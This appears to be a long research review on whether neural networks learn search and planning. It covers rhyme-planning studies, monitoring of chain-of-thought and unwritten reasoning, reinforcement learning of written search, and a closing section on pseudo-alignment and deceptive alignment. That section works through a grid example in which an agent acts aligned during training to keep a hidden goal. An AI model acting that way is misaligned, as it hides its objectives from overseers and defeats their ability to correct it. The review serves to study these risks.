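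Hubinger and colleagues gave a broader reason to expect planning. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and predicting what people will do often means working out what they want and how they might get it. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system able to reason about people's optimisation could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own. They thought this could happen even in tasks that aren't explicitly about people, as long as people produced the training data.

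If they are right, the machinery would have to accept many different goals. A tenant's letter asking for a deposit back, a chess commentary and a murder mystery all involve people who want different things, and the text indicates what they want. This variety, which Sokoban training lacked, makes this one of the better arguments for general-purpose search in particular.

But a model can often predict the result of a plan without repeating the planning. Tenants who want their deposits back tend to write similar letters, so a model can predict much of a new letter from stored patterns. In the hardest cases, the model couldn't repeat the planning, because a novelist may have spent months on a plot, while the model has one forward pass for each token. The human-modelling argument is a good reason to look for planning inside language models, but it can't be used to estimate how much to expect.

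### A rhyme before its line

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could answer with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, the researchers found activity that represented the word "rabbit".

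Lindsey and colleagues then changed that activity. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing "rabbit" made the model choose other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The rest of the line changed as well, to "His hunger was a powerful habit". Lindsey and colleagues could also insert a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model would end the line with it.

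The change in the middle of the line matters most because it shows that the planned word had already influenced the words before it. The phrase "like a starving" suits a rabbit but not a habit. If the model had looked for a rhyme only when it got to the end of the line, the rhyme could not have affected the earlier words. The study's weakness is that it rests on a small number of examples from one model. Outside researchers can't repeat it because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private.

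### The forward and backward conditions

Hanna and Ameisen turned this kind of evidence into a definition. On their account, a model plans if its internal activity represents a later word or concept in a way that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits the word.

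A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition. But the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the second condition fails. The model has recalled a fact early without planning the sentence around it.

The financial-records sentence can meet both conditions, because "accountant" determines the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested it and many similar sentences on five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five were good at choosing "a". The two smallest never chose "an", the next two sometimes did, and only the largest chose it reliably, in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

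To see how the largest model did this, the researchers broke its layers down into features, much as Lin and colleagues did with a chess network. The influence runs in this order:

- Features for accounting and accountants become active at the word "is".
- They activate features that promote "accountant" as a word to write.
- Those in turn activate features that promote "an".

When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero in sentences that a model had got right, the model became worse at choosing "an". When they multiplied the same features by five in sentences that it had got wrong, it became much better at choosing "an". Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". This makes sense if the model defaults to "a" and uses the planned noun only to switch to "an".

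A less interesting possibility is that the features for "accountant" add directly to the score for "an", like a stored association between two words that often appear together. The researchers tested this by strengthening the same features while holding all the others fixed, so that any influence had to be direct. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to believe of their second task, in which the model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose "is" because the answer is 1.

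The second task also shows that a model can meet one condition without the other. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number of dogs but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They had the later word available but didn't use it to choose the earlier one. Yet the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had planning features, and strengthening these features helped. When those models failed on "an", far fewer of the features were active than when they succeeded. So this kind of planning probably develops gradually, with the parts present before they work reliably.

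Results were weaker on a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la". The planning features in this task responded to the English noun, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't indicate which article to use.

### Couplets in the Qwen-3 models

Choosing an article requires planning only a very short way ahead, since the noun usually comes straight after it, but couplets allow longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

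The larger models mostly wrote the second line with little sign of a plan. Near its end, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. These made the models copy features for the rhyming sound, such as "-ayed", from the end of the first line. The copied features stayed active until the models wrote a rhyming word.

To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is a large effect, since they rhymed only 60% of the time before the intervention.

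If the models also planned backwards, the words they wrote while being steered towards the new rhyme should have led up to it better than their original words did. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each version and had the models fill it in, still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models were about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version, so the researchers concluded that there was no strong backward planning.

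Their other result is less clear. When they stopped steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original words but only about 60% after the words written for the new rhyme. The difference could mean that the new words favoured the new rhyme. But the researchers had selected couplets that originally rhymed, which raises the first figure, so it's hard to know how much of the difference the new words caused.

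The largest models did seem to plan short phrases. In some of their couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened these features in unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

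### Why other studies found more planning, or less

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and described implicit planning as universal among them. Ma and Rui's experiments seem to suggest otherwise, since only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information stored at the line break.

| Study | Where the researchers intervened | What counted as planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
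| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | The new line leads up to the new rhyme better than the old line did | Little sign of it in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | All activity at the last word or the line break | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | A steering pattern at the last word or the line break | The rhyme changes, and the second line by itself hints at it | All 23 models, some weakly |

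Maar and colleagues made their steering pattern by comparing many first lines. To steer from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they took

1.5 × (average activity for "-ain" lines − average activity for "-ick" lines)

and added it at a single token. At the last word of the first line, this produced the new rhyme about as often as most of the models normally rhymed. At the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

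The last result agrees with Ma and Rui's findings, though they didn't test Gemma2. Ma and Rui also repeated their own experiment in the largest model of each family, using steering instead of patching, and got the same pattern. The two studies' findings about what the models do are therefore nearly the same, and the disagreement is over whether information at the last word counts as a plan.

Replacing the activity at the last word of a poem's first line probably doesn't show whether a model plans its rhymes. That word is part of the input, and the activity there represents it, so in the early layers, replacing the activity for "dark" with the activity for "night" is nearly the same as editing the poem. A model that only looks back at the previous line when it needs a rhyme would respond in the same way as a model that had planned. The line break contains no rhyming word, so any rhyme information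 there must have come from an earlier token.

Ma and Rui traced how information about the rhyme moves from the last word of a line to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, patching changes the rhyme only at the last word. Around layer 30, that effect drops sharply and patching the line break starts to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. Both figures come from five pairs of prompts, and in the larger experiment the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

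Maar and colleagues also tested whether the models prepared for the rhyme earlier in the line. They removed the last word of each second line and had the model fill in the gap without the first line. If the model had prepared for its rhyme in "And stood for years, enduring every trick", words ending in "-ick" should come up more often than chance. The intended rhyme came up more often than chance in every model. After steering, the new rhyme came up at close to the same rate.

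This test can detect weaker preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's. They left the first line in place, so a model could get the rhyme from there without using any faint hint in the second line. This test is also easier to pass without planning, because rhyming words can belong to the same subject, as "night" and "light" do, and a second line that stays on that subject may hint at the rhyme. Averaging over 85 lines for each rhyme removes much of the subject matter from the steering pattern, but it can't remove a meaning that most of the rhyming words share.

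The detailed findings about the models' internals agree more than the headline claims do. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line. In four couplets that Maar and colleagues examined closely, patching these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. One line's ending changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". This plan covers a few words, much like the phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found, and most of the evidence from open models suggests planning on about this scale.

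Ordinary text seems to involve even less planning. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in general writing and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

### Whether the models weigh alternatives

A model could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions while representing only one plan. It could activate a representation of "rabbit" by association and then write towards it without evaluating any alternatives, which would be look-ahead without search.

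Hanna and Ameisen, Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues did not test whether a model compares several candidate plans within one forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is consistent with such a comparison, because another option was available as soon as the first was gone, but a ranked list of associations would also produce it. Like a table of word frequencies, every language model has scored alternatives in a trivial sense, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

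The experiment with "green" is weak evidence that the model doesn't compare candidate words. If it had checked candidates against the goal of rhyming, it might have rejected "green", which obviously doesn't rhyme, but it wrote the word anyway. The evidence is weak because the inserted activity may have been strong enough to override any check, or the check may happen earlier.

Cruz's work on rival lines of play in chess suggests a better experiment. Researchers would look for a line break where two possible rhymes are active, then change only how well one of them would fit the rest of the line. If the model switched to the other rhyme, and the switch depended on a representation of how well each one fitted, that would be good evidence of search.

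Even then the search might be very narrow. The rhyming mechanism is retargetable in a small way, since it works towards "-ight" as readily as "-ain" when researchers change the target. But Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the same model answers questions, where it also plans ahead by choosing articles to suit upcoming nouns, and that a different head matters for that task. Hanna and Ameisen similarly concluded that models acquire planning piecemeal, learning it first for tasks that are common and reduce the loss most. This is some evidence against a general-purpose planner in models of this size, since such a planner would presumably use the same mechanism for rhymes and articles.

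Some evidence suggests that later training adds to planning. Across the 23 models, versions trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on Maar and colleagues' measures than those trained only on text. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's expectation that models plan more once they have to continue from text they generated themselves. But the measures of planning and rhyming rise together, so the higher scores could just mean that instruction-trained models are more likely to rhyme when a prompt asks for a rhyming couplet.

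### Hard problems without written steps

The models in these experiments are small compared with the leading commercial ones, which can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Companies and governments want to know how much harder, because they monitor AI systems partly by reading the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer, and this method misses any reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

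*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

In one of the institute's tests, models had to answer maths problems without writing any working. The testers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

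*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures a longer trend in a similar way. It rates models by the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning, based on how long the tasks take people. That length has been doubling about once a year. An earlier study found that the length of software tasks models can do with written reasoning doubles every 182 days, about twice as fast. At those rates, models could do tasks about 4 times as long after two years without written reasoning, and software tasks about 16 times as long with it. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to written reasoning.

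GPT-6 Astra's result looks like a jump above this trend. An increase from 6 minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings. Redwood Research's doubling times range from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject, so this would normally take about two to three years. The comparison is rough because the two organisations used different problems.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where this ability comes from. Its researchers found that models reason better without written steps if pretraining has given them a lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

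perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, the same uncertainty as choosing among five equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

Pretraining optimizes only for better predictions, yet models that predict better also get further on hard problems without writing out intermediate steps. This correlation doesn't show what the extra ability consists of, because larger models, which have lower perplexity, usually also have more layers for computation and more capacity to store facts and rules.

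Changes to a model's design can also loosen the limits on search in a single forward pass. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the report is correct, those limits are looser for GPT-6 Astra, and Musat's theorem about looped networks and short programs is more relevant to it.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure opaque serial depth, a concept from researchers at Google DeepMind. It is the length of the longest chain of calculation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as written text. In an ordinary transformer with 100 layers, the chain is roughly 100 layers long, since each written token ends it. Running all the layers four times per token would raise it to about 400. This depth limits how much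 unwritten search a model could do, but it does not show whether the model searches.

The maths results don't settle that either. A student may spend 40 minutes trying one approach after another, but a model that solves the same problem may have recognised its type at once and known which method works. Language models do arithmetic differently from people, by combining many small rules. The student's time measures how hard the problem is for people, so it can't show whether the model tried several approaches or recognised the right one immediately. Similarly, strong play alone could not establish that Leela looks ahead. Redwood Research also acknowledges that its benchmarks include some questions of factual recall, which need little reasoning.

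Unwritten reasoning is also very uneven. A reader's comment on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a countdown in which the model must replace every multiple of 7 with a fixed piece of text. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 couldn't do this reliably, even with numbers below 100. The commenter links the failure to other evidence that models struggle to retrieve and combine several facts in one forward pass, and thinks this ability is improving with scale. This is an informal observation about an older model. But a general-purpose procedure for checking each option against a goal should make such a countdown easy, while a large collection of separately learned skills could easily have a gap there.

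## Search written out as text by reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Much of that text looks like a search, in which the model tries an approach, checks it, gives it up and tries another. A single forward pass would have to fit the whole search into a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes the search out can spread it over thousands of passes.

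### Text as working memory

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from that result and use all the layers again.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times, and a model has to give the final order. Researchers widely believe that a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve this in one pass if there are enough rearrangements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve it by writing intermediate steps. For example, it could write down the new order after each rearrangement, so it only has to apply one rearrangement at a time.

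How much a transformer can compute depends on how much text it writes. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds only a little power, while a number proportional to the length is enough for problems like the cups. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on its text can imitate any computer program by keeping the program's memory in the tokens it writes. These theorems show what a transformer could do with some set of weights, but they don't show whether training will find those weights.

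Writing out its reasoning also lets a model vary the length of its calculation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines search as a process in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results so far. A forward pass always ends at the last layer, but a chain of thought can end when the model finds a solution.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this kind of search with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. One of their puzzles gives the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32. There are up to 3,888 ways to combine all four numbers, but a written search might need only a few lines:

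1. Try 30 + 4 = 34, which is 2 too high.
2. The remaining numbers are 25 and 3. Their difference is 22 and their sum is 28, so neither gives the 2 that is needed.
3. Drop this idea and return to the original four numbers.
4. Work backwards from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers need to make 8.
5. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8.
6. Check the whole answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

Gandhi and colleagues look for four habits in such text, all of which appear here: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The failed attempt stays in the text, so the model can avoid repeating it, though it may still do so.

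### Rewarding only the answer

The best-documented case of such behaviour growing during training is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it problems in maths, coding and logic. It prompted the model to write its reasoning between two tags and then its answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

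The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program scores each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the code it contains.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which measures how it did relative to the other answers to the same question:

   advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

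4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap limits how much credit a large change in probability can earn, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the tags properly. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, including tokens in a false start that the model later abandoned. If answers that backtrack succeed more often than others, training will make backtracking more common, even though nobody rewarded it directly. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

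Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. The count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

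These word counts are weak evidence of search. Longer answers contain more of most words, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became much more frequent. Still, the gain in accuracy is large, and DeepSeek's published examples show the model stopping to re-examine its work.

R1-Zero also avoided the all-or-nothing problem that made small transformers fail at graph search. Its base model could already sometimes solve some of the problems, so training had successes to reinforce from the start.

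### Where the habits come from

Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on worked Countdown solutions that displayed them. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the worked solutions showed the right habits but all reached wrong answers. Solutions of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text left it at roughly 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone didn't help. Further pretraining on maths pages chosen for these habits also brought Llama level with Qwen.

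This is good evidence that reinforcement learning works better when the model already backtracks sometimes. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges in its appendix that R1-Zero's base model had been trained on a large amount of written reasoning from the web, including many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which is a reason to think that R1-Zero had the same advantage.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 17 of 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that didn't use the word, the trained model still almost never used it. In OLMo-3, "wait" was rare after ordinary pretraining. It became about a hundred times more common in the next stage, whose data included reasoning text, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

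The same 18 runs raised accuracy on a set of maths problems by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Some of that gain came from very low starting scores under the prompts used, but the result shows that a model can improve greatly without visibly reconsidering its work. Kou and colleagues also taught a small model to write "wait" and then applied reinforcement learning, which removed the word completely while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning strengthened the backtracking that Llama had been taught, possibly because trial and error helps more in Countdown than in maths problems with a standard method.

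A word is also an imperfect sign of a behaviour. Late in its Countdown training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just listed combinations until it found the right one, so a count of "wait" would miss that search. Asking another model to label the behaviour, as Gandhi and colleagues did, can also be unreliable. In Kou and colleagues' study, one AI judge's labels showed revisions becoming less common during training, while human experts found that they became more common.

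### New abilities or more frequent old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave each model many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

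pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
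|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones. They also found that a base model gave high probability to answers written by its trained version, though this test used only two problems. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did expand what the model could solve.

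*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the decline differently. Training usually samples only a few answers per problem. If one of eight is correct, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can't raise pass@256. It can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which makes it worse at other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong, and penalised those answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

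They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. This result doesn't quite show a new ability, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts fails 256 in a row about 77% of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the most useful middle position. A long solution works only if every step does, so small improvements in single steps multiply. If each step is 80% reliable, a 60-step solution succeeds about once in 650,000 attempts. At 98%, it succeeds 30% of the time. Training could produce this change by improving only steps the model could already take, and the result would in practice be a new ability.

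Other evidence is mixed on whether training creates new abilities or strengthens existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened internal features already linked to reasoning, but that 13 features became active only during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. In *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a trillion-parameter model first expanded the range of problems it could solve and then became more reliable within that range. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems at the edge of what the base model can do.

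The dispute has only limited importance for search. A high pass@256 is useful only if something outside the model picks out the correct attempt, but a model that searches within one answer has to detect its own failures and decide when to stop. Pretraining seems to supply most of the individual steps, and reinforcement learning trains the model to combine them reliably enough for the search to work.

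### The strongest candidate for general-purpose search

Written search comes closer to general-purpose search than anything researchers have found in the chess or Sokoban networks. The Sokoban network can only take boxes to targets, whereas a reasoning model gets its goal from the prompt, so it can switch from making the number 32 to making 31, proving a theorem or finding a bug in a program. It can be given new goals in any field where it can propose sensible steps and judge the results.

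The Countdown solution also meets all the competing definitions of search. The text compares several candidates and states the objective explicitly, and the same model can be given a very broad range of goals.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits spread beyond the training tasks. R1-Zero trained on maths, coding and logic, but it correctly answered 75.8% of the questions in a test of doctoral-level science. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, correctly answered 59.1%. Better step-by-step calculation would also help with science questions, so this doesn't show that search itself carried over.

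The written text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which written reflection mostly confirmed the model's existing answer and rarely changed it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model can also revise an answer without writing anything.

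Some of the written checks, however, respond to real mistakes. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and had a trained version of OLMo-3 continue them. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases, compared with 25.4% when there was no error. The base model's figures were 47.1% and 19.9%, so training made the word a better signal of errors but also produced more false alarms.

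A reasoning model's written search resembles AlphaZero's search. Each forward pass proposes or evaluates a step, probably using many heuristics, and the text records the search tree. Unlike AlphaZero, the reasoning model has no separate program to manage the tree.

### How systematic the search is

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call a search systematic if every move is legal, it reaches a solution, and it includes no unnecessary steps. They found that reasoning models of early 2025 often failed to search this way. In the 24 Game, which is Countdown with a target of 24, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before finding a correct answer. QwQ-32B repeated a loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Models also returned to the wrong point after a dead end, or skipped whole branches.

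Lu and colleagues show why easy tests can hide this. Suppose a search has to follow a tree of depth d, explores the branch it needs with probability q at each decision, and can succeed by finding any one of m solutions. Their formula for its chance of success is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q at 95%, this gives:

| Depth of the tree | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
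| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

The formula treats the solutions as independent, but nearby solutions share branches, so the right-hand column is probably too optimistic. The researchers also asked six models, including OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of possible orderings grew.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and listing every possibility is an unusually strict test. A search with good heuristics can skip most of the tree and still count as general-purpose, just as people can plan a trip without listing every route.

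*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly which failures matter. The researchers turned the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, into a tree and checked which branches could still lead to a solution. They used logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems. For each failure, the table gives the typical share of an attempt's text that it used up, not counting the faulty step itself, and how the odds of a wrong answer compared with those of similar attempts without that failure.

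| Failure | Further text used up | Odds of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving a known result again | 0.3% | 0.98 times |
| Continuing from a rejected idea | 0.4% | 0.66 times |
| Abandoning a branch that could still work | 20.8% | 1.07 times |
| Drawing a conclusion the facts don't allow | 2.6% | 2.90 times |

Repetition and poor choices of branch rarely kept this model from the correct answer. Abandoning a good branch wasted a lot of text, but the model usually still answered correctly. Invalid steps hurt accuracy far more, because the model's own checks seldom caught them. The figure for abandoned branches is the least certain, since human reviewers agreed with only 32% of the cases flagged as abandoned too early.

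Li and colleagues also found that when a simpler, word-based method flagged a change of direction as premature, the model was abandoning a dead end about half the time. So at least some of the model's backtracking is for good reason.

More backtracking isn't necessarily better, though. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves in spatial puzzles. Weaker models often did, which helped them solve more puzzles. Stronger models rarely did, even though undoing mistakes could have helped them too.

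### Whether this search is accidental

R1-Zero's search counts as accidental because nobody at DeepSeek wrote a search procedure for it or rewarded it for backtracking, although the designers hoped that better reasoning would emerge. It is less accidental than the Sokoban network's planning, however, because that network had no examples to copy. R1-Zero's base model was trained on many solutions by people and other models, some of which probably included wrong turns and corrections. Such solutions can show the steps of a search, whereas Leela Chess Zero learned only from the results of one.

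Search is less accidental in later models. DeepSeek trained the full R1 model partly on about 600,000 examples of written reasoning that led to correct answers, and used the same data to teach smaller models. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a training method that goes further and teaches search deliberately, by including failed branches so that a model learns to recognise a dead end and return to an earlier choice.

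Written search is therefore strong evidence that neural networks can learn broad, retargetable search, but weaker evidence that they would learn it without examples. Even when developers teach a model to search, they usually rely on training, rather than a hand-written rule, to teach it to judge whether a half-finished solution is worth continuing.

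## What emergent search does and does not add to the risk

A reasoning model that searches for a proof is usually doing what its user asked. Search becomes dangerous when it serves a goal that nobody intended, and the argument for expecting this has six steps:

1. Training produces a network that searches.
2. The search is general, so it works for many kinds of goal.
3. It serves an inner objective that stays the same from one situation to the next.
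4. That objective differs from the one the developers intended.
5. The difference survives training and testing.
6. The system is in a position to act on it.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and finding a search inside a network settles little beyond the first.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What finding a search leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces search | Probes and interventions inside networks | Whether the search controls behaviour, since Leela's late layers can override a winning move |
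| The search is general | Giving one network new kinds of goal, not just new positions | How wide a range of goals it accepts |
| It serves a stable inner objective | Whether behaviour fits the same goal across many situations | Whether the goal comes from the weights or from the prompt |
| The objective differs from the intended one | Situations where the two goals call for different actions | What the objective is |
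| The difference survives training and testing | Varied training, and tests in which misbehaviour would seem to pay | Whether more training removes the difference or only hides it |
| The system can act on it | Tests of ability, and the access that people give it | Which safeguards stand in the way |

The search that reasoning models write out is good evidence for the first two steps but poor evidence for the third, because the goal normally comes from the prompt. Planning within a forward pass could serve a goal stored in the weights, but it rarely extends more than a few words ahead in the open language models that Hanna and Ameisen examined.

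### Pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues' example of mazes with red doors shows how an inner objective can go wrong unnoticed. An agent that seeks anything red earns full reward in those mazes, so training doesn't correct it.

The agent could then be tested in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If it goes to a blue door, its objective has carried over as intended, which Hubinger and colleagues call robust alignment. If it navigates skilfully to a red object, it was only pseudo-aligned, meaning that its inner objective matched the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere. If it wanders around and reaches nothing, the failure is one of ability rather than of goal.

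Many objectives can fit the same training data, and most of them are not the intended one. In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp lights. An agent that maximises button presses behaves just like one that maximises light. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training selects the agent by its actions, which are the same either way.

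Training may favour a substitute goal if it is easier to compute. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing a toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply wants to avoid pain needs much less computation. Pressure to save computation could therefore make inner optimisers less common but make those that do appear more likely to pursue substitute goals.

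Better reasoning can also expose a bad objective that a system's mistakes had hidden. Suppose a cleaning robot's objective is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence, and its model of the world wrongly counts removed dirt as destroyed. The robot cleans well, but once that error is corrected, cleaning no longer serves its objective.

### Deceptive alignment

More varied training should remove many of these mismatches. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible exception called deceptive alignment, in which an inner optimiser comes to represent what training rewards and acts accordingly while keeping a different objective.

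One example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its inner objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the weights only during the first two. If the agent goes to B in either of those, training replaces its objective with reaching A.

| Strategy | Two training episodes | Three later episodes | Visits to B |
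|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B straight away | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

Going to A during training is the better strategy for reaching B, and it makes the agent look perfectly aligned throughout training. It also protects the agent's objective, because training puts little pressure on an objective to change when the behaviour already earns full reward.

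The example depends on three conditions, all of which Hubinger and colleagues consider necessary:

- The objective has to extend beyond the next weight update. An agent concerned only with the current episode would go to B at once.
- The agent has to model what training selects for, or it would have no reason to prefer A.
- It has to expect the threat of modification to end, or waiting would gain it nothing.

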